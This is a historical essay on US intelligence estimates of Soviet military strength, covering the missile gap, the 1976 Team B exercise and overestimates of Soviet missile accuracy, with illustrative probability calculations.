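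Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, called the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers at all. But the Soviet missile was the one threat to American security that had no answer, and he felt that the agencies could not stay silent. The unequal consequences of overestimating and underestimating the threat had thus shaped the estimate itself, although the gravity of the danger was not evidence of how many missiles there were.

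The public heard about the estimates mostly from people who wanted to use them. Air Force generals said publicly that the Soviet Union could destroy American retaliatory forces, and influential senators, including Johnson and John F. Kennedy, supported them. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Kennedy then made the missile gap a central issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign. Historians disagree about whether he believed in the gap or found it too useful to question. His claims did resemble the secret estimates, which had barely changed by election day.

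### Why photographs settled it

In August 1960 the first successful satellite of the Corona programme photographed the Soviet Union and dropped its film back to earth. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and they improved quickly. In June 1961 the agencies still could not confirm any launch site outside the test range, but they estimated 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had positively identified three sites under construction, all designed for a new, smaller missile. They cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department published.

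Soviet missile launch sites were hard to hide from overhead cameras because they needed railway spurs, support buildings and large pads. The agencies concluded that even the simpler sites had taken at least two years to build, so photographs could help analysts forecast future deployments as well as count missiles already in service. The September forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. Bomber factories and airfields were just as visible, and estimates of both bombers and missiles improved once analysts could count them.

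Wide coverage also made a failure to find launch sites stronger evidence that they did not exist. The June estimate implied at least ten operational sites. Suppose they were scattered at random over the likely areas and American cameras had seen a tenth of those areas, an invented figure. The chance of missing all ten would be about 35 per cent, so an analyst who had found none could reasonably still believe they existed. By September the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. At one half, the chance of missing all ten falls to about one in a thousand. The Army's argument about negative evidence, already correct in 1960, was therefore much stronger in 1961.

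In October 1960 a missile exploded at the test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people, and analysts slowly realised that the Soviets had been testing a replacement for the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous programme when there was practically nothing. The CIA did not rely on his word alone, but his account and the explosion helped explain why the photographs showed so little.

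### Which agencies estimated high

The Air Force stood to gain bombers and missiles from a large Soviet threat, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Under a simple theory of bureaucratic interest, the Air Force should give the highest figures and the other two services the lowest. The record allows a rough test of this theory because the agencies forecast the number of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 three times and recorded their disagreements. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a paper for the head of CIA analysis, and the June 1961 figures come from CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

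| Forecast issued | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | State Department | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | towards 200 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | between 150 and 200, towards the high side | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 75–125 | a few |
| Actual, mid-1961 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The services fall in the order the theory predicts. Parkinson and Potter likewise write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate "supported the short-term interests of the individual services". The gap was widest for the most distant years, for which there was the least evidence. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast 1,450 launchers for 1966, but the actual number levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965.

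The State Department's estimate in February 1960 was as high as the Air Force's, which is hard to explain by budget interests because the department had no missiles to buy. It argued that Soviet planners would think a larger force worth the extra effort. This is a judgement about intentions, and diplomats who had just been through Khrushchev's ultimatum over Berlin may have found it easy to believe. In June 1961 State also asked that the estimate include both the force the Soviets probably had and the largest they could have, which it put at 200. A department that added such a figure out of prudence would look alarmist even if it had nothing to gain.

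All the agencies at first assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 in quantity, and this assumption raised the estimates more than anything the Air Force added. Institutional interest also does not explain most of the error. In February 1960 the services' estimates differed by 45 launchers, but even the lowest was 136 too high. The CIA had no missile budget, and its figure that August was still 150. The Army and Navy dropped the SS-6 assumption sooner than the others. They may have analyzed this question better, or they may have been readier to notice evidence against a rival service's case.

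The Navy could have benefited from either a high or a low estimate of Soviet missile strength. It was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that a Soviet strike on land bases could not destroy, and a large Soviet missile force would have made Polaris look more necessary. Because the theory that the services shaped estimates to suit their interests fits either result, the Navy's actual estimate gives it little support.

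The best evidence that self-interest influenced the Air Force's estimates is that they stayed high after the photographs came in. In September 1961, when the agreed figure fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, the Air Force still believed there had been about 50 in the middle of the year, partly because it thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial capability. That reasoning was poor, since Khrushchev was bluffing, but it does not prove bad faith. Air Force intelligence had long held that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and Garthoff finds the same dissent in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. Its officers may have sincerely believed estimates that also served the Air Force's interests. To distinguish sincere belief from self-interest, a historian would need private papers in which the officers gave a lower figure, or a case in which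 the Air Force would have gained by estimating low.

### What the United States bought because of it

Nobody can reliably estimate how much the two gaps cost the United States, because that would mean comparing the forces it bought with those it would have bought had it known the truth. But the February 1960 forecast did not cause the American plans for protected missile sites, due to enter service after 1961, or the development of Polaris. The sites were among the approved programmes that the forecast's drafters treated as fixed, and Polaris was also in development. The American plans in fact influenced the forecast. Protected sites would be harder to destroy, so the drafters calculated that the Soviets would need far more missiles.

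The estimates most likely had a direct effect on decisions made between the alarm of late 1957 and September 1961, when the estimates were corrected. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman, a new land-based missile. He had campaigned on the missile gap, and the official estimates had not yet fallen. But *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, reports that McNamara and his deputy had studied the Corona photographs in January without finding any launchers, and that McNamara said in February that there was no evidence of a large Soviet building effort. So the administration had reason to doubt the gap before it asked for the money.

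McNamara later said that the United States had enlarged its arsenal as a hedge. In his 1967 speech on deterrence, he said that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States would not have needed so large a force if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. On this account, much of the excess came from worst-case planning, which did not depend on believing in the missile gap. Even with a perfect count of existing launchers, McNamara would have had reason to order some missiles early, because they could take longer to build than the roughly two years of warning that photographs gave.

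## The Team B exercise of 1976

The missile gap left the American intelligence agencies with a reputation for exaggerating Soviet strength, but by the mid-1970s critics were accusing them of understating it. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a leading specialist on nuclear weapons, published evidence that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. Their forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles had indeed been too low for much of the 1960s. Wohlstetter's charge helped bring about an experiment in competitive analysis, in which outside experts examined the same evidence as the agencies' analysts to see whether the two groups would reach different conclusions. The outside experts became known as Team B and the agencies' analysts as Team A.

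### How the exercise came about

In *Team B*, the historian Richard Pipes (1986) lists Wohlstetter's charge among several things that worried the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work for the White House. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, which made the board doubt the agencies further. The revision was weaker evidence against the agencies than it seemed, because analysts had already counted the Soviet missile launchers in satellite photographs. The higher estimate could simply mean that the same missiles cost more than the CIA had thought.

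In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that the National Security Council run a competitive analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, did not want outsiders second-guessing his staff. He suggested, with the support of all the agency chiefs, that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the board did so, found weaknesses in the estimate and asked again for a competitive analysis in April 1976.

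George Bush had replaced Colby by then. The CIA had also reviewed its own record on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives, and the results were damning. Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, later said that they gave Bush "absolutely no option" but to accept the exercise. By June Bush had agreed, on condition that he, not the White House, would run it.

### Three panels and their opponents

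Three outside panels examined the three subjects the CIA had reviewed. Pipes led the panel on strategic objectives, and most writers use the name Team B for that panel alone. He was a Harvard professor who knew Russian history well but, by his own account, feared he knew too little about missile engineering.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate committee found that people from the advisory board took an active part in the selection, while Pipes insists that the CIA chose the team. He recalls that the agency approached two other people before him. He also recalls taking two names from its list and proposing others, of whom it accepted seven and rejected two. His memory is not always reliable, since he says the board took its worries to President Nixon at the beginning of 1975, months after Nixon had resigned.

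Team B acknowledged in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), since declassified by the CIA, that its members were selected from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The members included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Before accepting, Pipes asked officials whether the panel should act as a judge or an advocate. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. The assignment was defensible because an advocate may find flaws that a neutral reader would miss. But a panel of pessimists instructed to argue would probably have reached a gloomy conclusion on almost any evidence, so the president could learn something from the panel's particular arguments but very little from its conclusion.

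The panel first met on 25 August 1976 and had about twelve weeks to finish. The CIA supplied the data its own analysts were using for that year's NIE on Soviet strategic forces, and let members read the most sensitive material at its headquarters. George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was among the experts who briefed them. His service had long dissented from the CIA's view of Soviet aims.

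The official analysts had started earlier and had to cover all Soviet strategic forces, while the panel could choose its topics. The two sides worked mostly apart and met formally three times after the outside panels had finished their first drafts. The Senate committee criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Observers might have mistaken the outsiders' higher rank and debating skill for stronger evidence.

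### What Soviet weapons were for

Team B disagreed with the agencies mainly about Soviet intentions. Satellites and listening devices revealed a great deal about Soviet weapons but almost nothing about their purpose. Analysts must assume some purpose to make sense of the weapons, and Team B argued that those who do this without noticing will assume that the rival thinks as they do, which it called mirror-imaging. Pipes later compared the problem to judging a man who buys a knife, since the knife cuts equally well whether he is a chef or the leader of a street gang.

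Team B argued that the agencies had projected onto Moscow the American belief that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only for deterrence. The agencies had expected the Soviets to slow their buildup once they caught up with the United States, and to move money into the civilian economy. The panel instead concluded from Soviet military writings that Soviet strategists followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as an instrument of policy, and that they discussed how to win a nuclear war.

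The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted forces able to fight and win a nuclear war, and it thought that Soviet construction confirmed this. The Soviets were building shelters for civilians and protecting factories, and they had hardened more than 700 military facilities against nuclear attack. The panel warned that Soviet leaders might expect to have enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

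The charge of mirror-imaging was largely fair. In 1964 the agencies wrote that they did not believe Moscow aimed to match the United States in strategic missiles and bombers. Even Garthoff, who criticizes the panel harshly, finds it hard to understand why the agencies were reluctant to foresee parity.

The panel's own account of Soviet aims was weak in a different way, because hardly any evidence could count against it. When Soviet leaders behaved cautiously, Team B attributed this to temporary military inferiority. When Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides, the panel assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion. It treated Soviet interest in arms control as a way of holding back the United States. Any of these readings might have been correct, but a Soviet government that sincerely accepted parity could have behaved in the same way.

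Preparing to win a war is also different from expecting to win it or wanting to fight it. Pipes opens his defence of the panel with a 1982 remark by Caspar Weinberger, the American Secretary of Defense. Asked whether the United States expected to win a nuclear war, Weinberger replied that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved impeachment. Pipes treats this as a healthy change in American thinking. If a Soviet defence minister had said the same thing, Team B would probably have quoted it as proof of a plan to fight and win.

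### Five hundred Backfires

The Backfire was a new Soviet medium bomber, and the agencies disagreed about whether it could threaten the United States as well as Europe and China. Most of them estimated that it could fly out about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refuelling. A recent CIA analysis of twelve flights had lowered that estimate to between 1,850 and 2,100.

Team B thought the dispute no longer mattered in practice, because every Backfire seen so far had a probe for in-flight refuelling. With two refuellings, even the shortest-ranged version would have a radius of more than 3,000 nautical miles. The panel pointed out that the United States classed its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber and planned to refuel it on the way to Soviet targets, although its unrefuelled radius was below the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

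The comparison was a reasonable way to show what the Backfire could do, but using it to infer Soviet plans was mirror-imaging, since it assumed that the Soviets would use a bomber as Americans would. The panel conceded that the available evidence was against this assumption. The Soviets had no large tanker fleet and had practised little refuelling. Their Backfires flew fairly short missions and did not use the Arctic bases from which bombers would set out for America.

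The panel inferred the Backfire's purpose partly from the number it expected the Soviets to build. They had just over 20 in service at two bases, and the panel expected "perhaps 500" to have been built by early 1984. The Soviets were also building the Fencer, a smaller strike aircraft that could reach most of the important targets in Western Europe. The panel reasoned that so many aircraft would be excessive for targets near the Soviet border alone, and that some of the Backfires were therefore meant for use against the United States.

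Team B forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984. Garthoff puts the actual number at 235. Soviet factories would have had to deliver about 67 a year to reach 500, but they averaged about 30. The panel cited good evidence of large-scale production and photographs of a growing factory, but its declassified text does not show how it arrived at 500. Soviet leaders could have decided after 1976 to build fewer, so the final count does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable at the time.

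The panel's use of the forecast is harder to defend. In 1956 the agencies had derived a number of bombers from a guess about what Soviet planners required. Team B reasoned in reverse, inferring what Soviet planners wanted from a number of bombers, most of which did not yet exist. The inference lost its basis when those bombers failed to appear. The Soviets eventually deployed the Backfire for missions around their borders, as the CIA had expected.

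### Submarine detection and missing evidence

American missile submarines could survive a surprise attack because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Soviet scientists were also studying non-acoustic methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or its wake. In 1975 U.S. intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of being able to detect and track submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

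The agencies had repeatedly admitted that they knew too little about the direction of Soviet research, yet they made a firm negative forecast for a whole decade. Team B reasonably objected to this. The panel thought that the US Navy held much relevant evidence, and it asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the result. Until then, it said, nobody could say more about the chance of Soviet success than that it was not zero.

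But the panel also tried to draw a conclusion from the lack of any visible result. Given how much the Soviets had spent, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested one possible implication was that the Soviets had already deployed some systems and would soon deploy more.

An example with invented probabilities shows what is right and wrong with this reasoning. Suppose an analyst gives the three possibilities below the probabilities in the middle column before looking for a Soviet system. If he then finds nothing, he can rule out a system he would have noticed, and the probabilities of the other two possibilities rise in proportion.

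| Possibility | Before looking | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviets have no working system | 60% | 86% |
| They have one that he would notice | 30% | 0% |
| They have one that he would miss | 10% | 14% |

The chance that the Soviets have any working system has fallen from 40 per cent to 14. A hidden system has become somewhat more likely, and the panel was right to that extent. Other starting figures would change the size of the fall, but the chance could never rise. If the Soviets are certain to hide any system they have, the analyst learns nothing from the search and the chance does not change.

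A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the object is hard to hide, as the missile sites of 1961 were. A detection device could be hidden inside an aircraft or a ship, so the failure to see one in 1976 was only weak evidence that none existed. The panel could fairly have said so, but it was wrong to treat that failure as a hint that a device did exist.

Garthoff reports that the threat never arose. However, he slightly misstates the panel's mistake when he writes that it found the lack of intelligence on Soviet development of these methods ominous. The panel believed there was plenty of intelligence about the research, but no evidence of a finished system.

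### The Senate's findings

The Senate committee's report of February 1978 examined how the two sides had worked and declined to judge which had been right about the Soviet Union. The committee thought that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that the two technical panels had clearly been useful, with a real exchange of views between the panels and the official analysts. The panels' narrower questions probably helped, because people who disagree about a missile's accuracy can at least argue over the same test data.

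The committee criticized the objectives panel much more harshly. It found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the panel had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, though its brief was to write alternatives to parts of the current one. Pipes answers that every official he spoke to let the panel decide how widely to inquire. He also recalls that soon after the panel started, the CIA asked it to avoid recriminations about the agency's record, and the panel refused. The committee did accept one of the panel's main complaints, since it found the official discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful.

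Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart, who saw the exercise as political, pointed out that pessimists already had a voice, since any agency could dissent and the Defense Department had more people on the official team in 1976 than either the CIA or the State Department.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the choice of members was sensible because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had missed the Soviet build-up, and these people had disagreed with those estimates. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, might have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap. The comparison shows that a one-sided panel can be right. But the sceptics of 1962 would have had satellite photographs to prove their case, while a president in 1976 had no comparable way to check Team B's view of what Soviet leaders wanted.

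Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two competing estimates without asking which is more accurate. Moynihan wanted to judge estimates by how well they predicted and explained events. Both men were right about the test, but in 1978 it was too early to apply it to forecasts that ran into the mid-1980s.

### Later verdicts

Garthoff applied that test after the Cold War and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE had proved wrong. On the points he checked, the errors always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. The Soviet Union never fielded the mobile missile defence he says Team B expected, and never converted its medium-range SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones, a possibility Team B had called a serious concern. He also says Team B overestimated the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles.

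The panel had also seen no sign that the needs of the civilian economy limited Soviet strategic forces, and did not expect them to in the foreseeable future. In fact, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military effort, and they kept it slow for the next nine years. Ten years after the exercise, Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for radical disarmament. Garthoff thinks the United States needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976. He also recommends Anne Cahn's 1998 history of the episode, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA*.

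Worst-case planning cannot excuse these one-sided errors, because Team B said that it was describing what Soviet leaders actually wanted.

Pipes defends Team B by citing Soviet doctrine and the scale of the Soviet build-up. He argues that CIA analysts shared the outlook of American universities, whose scientists assumed that any rational government would see nuclear weapons as they did. He also writes that the Soviet Union deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s while the United States deployed one. That count is a poor measure of the balance, because the one American improvement was to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The United States still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000 in 1980, according to Garthoff's figures. Garthoff also notes that the Soviets added 1,050 strategic missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, almost exactly what the United States had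 added in the previous five years.

The question of doctrine is less settled. Garthoff concedes that intelligence could not show whether Soviet leaders thought victory in a nuclear war was possible, and that nobody can fully resolve the question even now. He knows of no evidence that they believed this.

The panel still has defenders. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a set of excerpts published with a short introduction by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research organisation, credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. It warns that American analysts still make some of the mistakes the panel identified. The panel's warning about mirror-imaging is worth keeping, even though its forecasts did not hold up. But the excerpts omit the panel's acknowledgement that its members were chosen for their sombre views, which is the most common objection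 to the exercise, and keep the next sentence, in which the panel promised to look objectively at the evidence.

### The estimate and the leaks

The agencies issued their 1976 estimate on 21 December. Five days later the *New York Times* carried the claim that Team B had turned it "around 180 degrees", but the Senate committee found this claim incorrect. The CIA's text did say that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war came, but not whether they could realistically get them. The armed services' intelligence chiefs dissented because they believed that Moscow considered the goal attainable, and the State Department dissented because it believed that Moscow did not.

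Garthoff thinks that the panel encouraged the services and made the CIA more equivocal about Soviet aims, but that its direct effect was small. He attributes later shifts toward the panel's view of particular weapons to new evidence. The agencies had already begun to ask in 1974 whether Moscow was seeking some form of superiority. By March 1980 the main text of the estimates, much of it written by Bush's successor Stansfield Turner, again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence. NIPP maintains that the panel changed how the CIA saw the Soviet Union, but any such change did not last long in the estimates.

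The leaks probably mattered more. Bush and Leo Cherne, the advisory board's new chairman, had ordered secrecy, but details reached the press several times in a form the Senate committee called garbled and one-sided. The committee never established who was responsible. Newspaper readers learned that eminent experts had found the estimates too complacent. Readers could not see the classified evidence, and the official analysts could not easily answer in public.

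The timing gave the leaks political force. According to Garthoff, some members of the advisory board were then helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that wanted the United States to abandon arms talks and détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Moynihan said in 1978 that the panel's view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year.

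He did not show that the leaks caused this. Soviet deployments continued that year, and President Carter's own Secretary of Defense was puzzled by how hard Moscow was pushing. Hart saw the leaks as part of a campaign to justify new weapons, while Wallop dismissed as innuendo any suggestion that Team B had benefited from them. Opinion might well have hardened without the leaks, though Team B's reputation and access to secrets gave critics of détente authority they would otherwise have lacked.

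### What a fair exercise would need

The Senate committee wanted competitive analysis to continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. A representative panel would have avoided Team B's main fault, but its members might have negotiated the kind of hedged consensus that Wallop disliked in the official estimates. He preferred separate teams, each making the best case it could.

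In 1976 that would have required at least one more panel, to argue that the official estimate was too alarming. The State Department's dissent shows that there was a case to make. With opposing panels, the president could have seen which arguments stood up to criticism from the other side. Instead, he had an official estimate that already contained a wide range of views and a single panel pressing for a more alarming one.

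The teams would need to answer the same question, with similar time and equally senior people. A sponsor that already has a view, as the advisory board did, should not help to pick them. The same secrecy rules would have to apply to both teams, and if one team's conclusions became public, the government should release as much of the other's as it safely could.

Each team should also make forecasts that could prove wrong, with dates and probabilities attached. Team B's forecast of "perhaps 500" Backfires by early 1984 was one of its better claims, because anyone with access to the intelligence could later count the bombers. The panel offered no such test for its claim that Soviet leaders sought world domination, though it could have said what it would expect to see by 1980 if Moscow had accepted parity. Someone would then have to compare the forecasts with what happened, which for the Backfire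 would have meant waiting more than seven years.

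## Soviet missile accuracy and the window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, American intelligence knew quite precisely how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, because satellites could photograph the silos. In 1985 the journalist Michael Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* that the Soviets had 308 SS-18 missiles and 360 SS-19s. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Pavel Podvig (2008) reconstructed the Soviet missile force from Soviet documents, which give the same numbers for 1985.

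The agencies knew much less about how accurate the missiles were, and they made a serious mistake in estimating it. Missiles in silos are a countable capability, which an outsider can largely measure by counting objects, but their accuracy is an opaque capability, like the skill of an AI model, because it depends on qualities an outsider can't observe directly. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, and a Soviet warhead had to land close to a silo to destroy it. Whether a surprise attack could destroy most of these missiles therefore depended heavily on Soviet accuracy.

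### Where the warheads would land

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half its warheads land. American sensors could follow Soviet test flights, but analysts who knew where a warhead had landed still had to work out where the Soviets had aimed it. The agencies generally used the same test observations but disagreed about how to interpret them.

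Podvig relies mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The table compares American estimates with Soviet figures for the first Soviet missiles to carry several independently aimed warheads and for their later modified versions.

| Missiles | American estimates of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
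| First generation, in service from 1974 | 470 m, then 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Modified versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The agencies gave 470 metres as a limit. They thought the first missiles were no more accurate than that, which was correct if taken literally. After one of the 1976 outside panels pressed for a higher accuracy, the estimates generally assumed about 400 metres, which was further from the truth. Podvig thinks this change was too small to have mattered much by itself.

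The agencies made a more important error when the Soviet Union began testing the modified versions in October 1977. They had already forecast that the next generation of Soviet missiles would achieve a CEP of 280 metres in the early 1980s. Podvig thinks they mistook the modified missiles for that next generation, arriving early, and relied partly on the forecast when they credited them with similar or better accuracy.

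The Soviets had in fact left the bodies of the missiles almost unchanged and had mainly improved the guidance and the final stage that releases the warheads. One series of tests of the modified SS-17, the smallest of the three types, showed a CEP of about 400 metres. New missiles with a CEP of 220 metres did not enter service until 1988, and Moscow had decided to develop them only in 1983.

### What accuracy does to a silo

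Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a certain distance, called the lethal radius, which depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. Suppose also that misses scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern that is the same in every direction. By definition, half of the warheads miss by more than one CEP. The share that miss by more than two CEPs is one half to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent, because the exponent is the square of the distance measured in CEPs. The chance that a warhead destroys its silo is therefore:

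kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

The next table uses an illustrative lethal radius of 400 metres. In this example, the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, every warhead works, and the two warheads' errors are independent.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 20% | 636 |
| 470 m | 39% | 366 |
| 400 m | 50% | 250 |
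| 250 m | 83% | 29 |

An analyst who puts the CEP at 250 metres when it is really 400 will expect 29 silos to survive instead of 250. If only 85 per cent of the warheads work in a real attack, the expected survivors rise to about 87 and 331, but the gap between the estimates remains large.

Extra warheads could not easily make up for poor accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) explained that the first explosions over a silo would interfere with warheads arriving later, an effect called fratricide. This would probably limit the attacker to one or two explosions per target, or about 2,000 warheads for the Minuteman silos. By 1979 the Soviets had more than 3,000 warheads on their new missiles, so they had enough warheads but not enough accuracy. The office calculated that they could probably destroy 40 to 60 per cent of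 America's land-based missiles with a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (about 370 to 460 metres), and might destroy over 90 per cent with a CEP of about 600 feet (180 metres).

The intelligence agencies credited the Soviets with something close to the higher figure. In their 1981 NIE, they wrote that a well-executed strike with two warheads for each Minuteman silo could be expected to destroy about 75 to 80 per cent of the silos "today" and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig made a similar calculation using Soviet figures for accuracy, explosive power and numbers, and found that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability the agencies had attributed to it a decade earlier. His model is much simpler than theirs, but it agrees with their results when he uses their assumptions about accuracy and explosive power. The disagreement therefore comes from the agencies' beliefs about Soviet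 weapons, not their method of calculation.

### How the estimate became a window

Critics of American policy called the coming danger a "window of vulnerability". They expected it to open in the early 1980s, when the Soviets would be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force, and to close in the middle or late 1980s, when new American missiles would be ready. According to Podvig, many people at the time assumed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles by firing only 210 of their own 1,400.

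The United States would still have nuclear weapons on bombers and submarines after such an attack, but the critics argued that only the land-based missiles could attack Soviet silos. Without them, the president could still destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviets would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so he might decide not to retaliate. If Soviet leaders expected this, they could take greater risks in a crisis, even if they never launched the attack.

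The agencies also overestimated how many Soviet missiles would survive an American attack. American estimates of the blast pressure that Soviet silos could withstand started at 5,000 pounds per square inch, and some were several times higher. According to Soviet records, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. In 1978 the agencies estimated that about 650 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike, whereas Podvig puts the number at about 300 in 1979. The agencies also underestimated how many American missiles would survive a Soviet strike, projecting that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 would. Both errors skewed comparisons of the two sides' surviving missiles in the Soviet Union's favour.

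The main American response on land was the MX, a large and accurate missile designed to threaten Soviet silos. Planners at first wanted to move it through long underground trenches or between shelters so that the Soviets could not target it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend $111.2 billion on its strategic forces by 2000 if it relied on threatening Soviet cities, and that the MX would add $25.2 billion. Defense Secretary Weinberger often cited the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 in arguing for the MX, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985).

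Fear of Soviet accuracy does not explain every decision about the MX. In 1981 the Pentagon published a booklet claiming that the new Soviet missiles could destroy a large percentage of American launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* pointed out that the booklet's release coincided with the administration's decision to put the MX in refurbished silos from 1986. Officials who were certain that silos would not survive an attack would have had little reason to put their best missile in them. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos.

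### The CIA's change of mind

In 1985 the CIA increased its estimate of the SS-19's circular error probable, a measure of inaccuracy, by more than a third, to about 400 metres. A State Department official told Gordon that the missile was "no longer a silo killer". The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, disagreed in a footnote to that year's National Intelligence Estimate.

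The new CIA figure falls within the range in the Soviet records, so it was possible to estimate the SS-19's accuracy correctly from outside the Soviet Union. But the correction was incomplete. Officials told the New York Times that the SS-18 was still believed accurate enough to threaten silos, while the Soviet records give its modified version a CEP of about 370 metres, hardly better than the SS-19's. The SS-18's warheads were somewhat more powerful, which partly compensated for their inaccuracy.

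The revision had less effect on the argument for the MX than one might expect. One arms control specialist in the administration suggested that it could help defend the plan to put the MX in fixed silos, which would be safer from a less accurate Soviet force. Supporters could thus cite the higher estimate of Soviet accuracy to justify building the missile and the lower one to justify putting it in a silo.

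The estimates of the late 1970s were too high. To decide whether they were also inflated, a historian would need to know what measurements of Soviet tests showed at the time. If analysts assigned the modified missiles the accuracy that had been forecast for later ones, as Podvig suspects, they went beyond their evidence, though they may still have believed the result.

### Was the threat only early?

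Soviet accuracy improved from about 700 metres in the mid-1970s to 220 metres in 1988, so the agencies correctly predicted the improvement but got the date wrong. A missile planned for 1986 would have been in service when the more accurate Soviet weapons arrived. There were still few of these weapons in 1990, when the Soviets had 58 of the newest SS-18s and 56 of a new type in silos, the SS-24, with ten warheads each. That made about 1,140 highly accurate warheads, a little over half the number needed to aim two at every Minuteman silo.

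The Soviet Union could have improved the accuracy of its missiles faster than it did. Between 1978 and 1980 it tested a warhead that used radar to steer itself to its target, and it considered deploying guided warheads in large numbers. It shelved the project in 1980, resumed it in 1984 and never deployed the result. Podvig argues that a government bent on destroying American silos would not have cancelled such a weapon. That is good evidence about Soviet aims, but an American planner in 1979 could not have known that the weapon would never be deployed, so he had some reason to prepare for a more accurate Soviet force than the one that existed.

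Podvig adds that the Soviets put far more effort into surviving an attack than into accuracy. They built mobile missiles and early-warning radars, and designed missiles that could be launched within three minutes of an attack on their silos. A country planning to strike first might also want to protect its remaining missiles, so this evidence is less decisive than the cancelled warhead. In 1981 and 1982 the agencies also predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by 1988, assuming Moscow would ignore the limits in the SALT II arms treaty. Podvig's figures add up to about 6,500 for that year, roughly what Soviet planners had aimed for since the early 1970s.

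### How far to trust the Soviet figures

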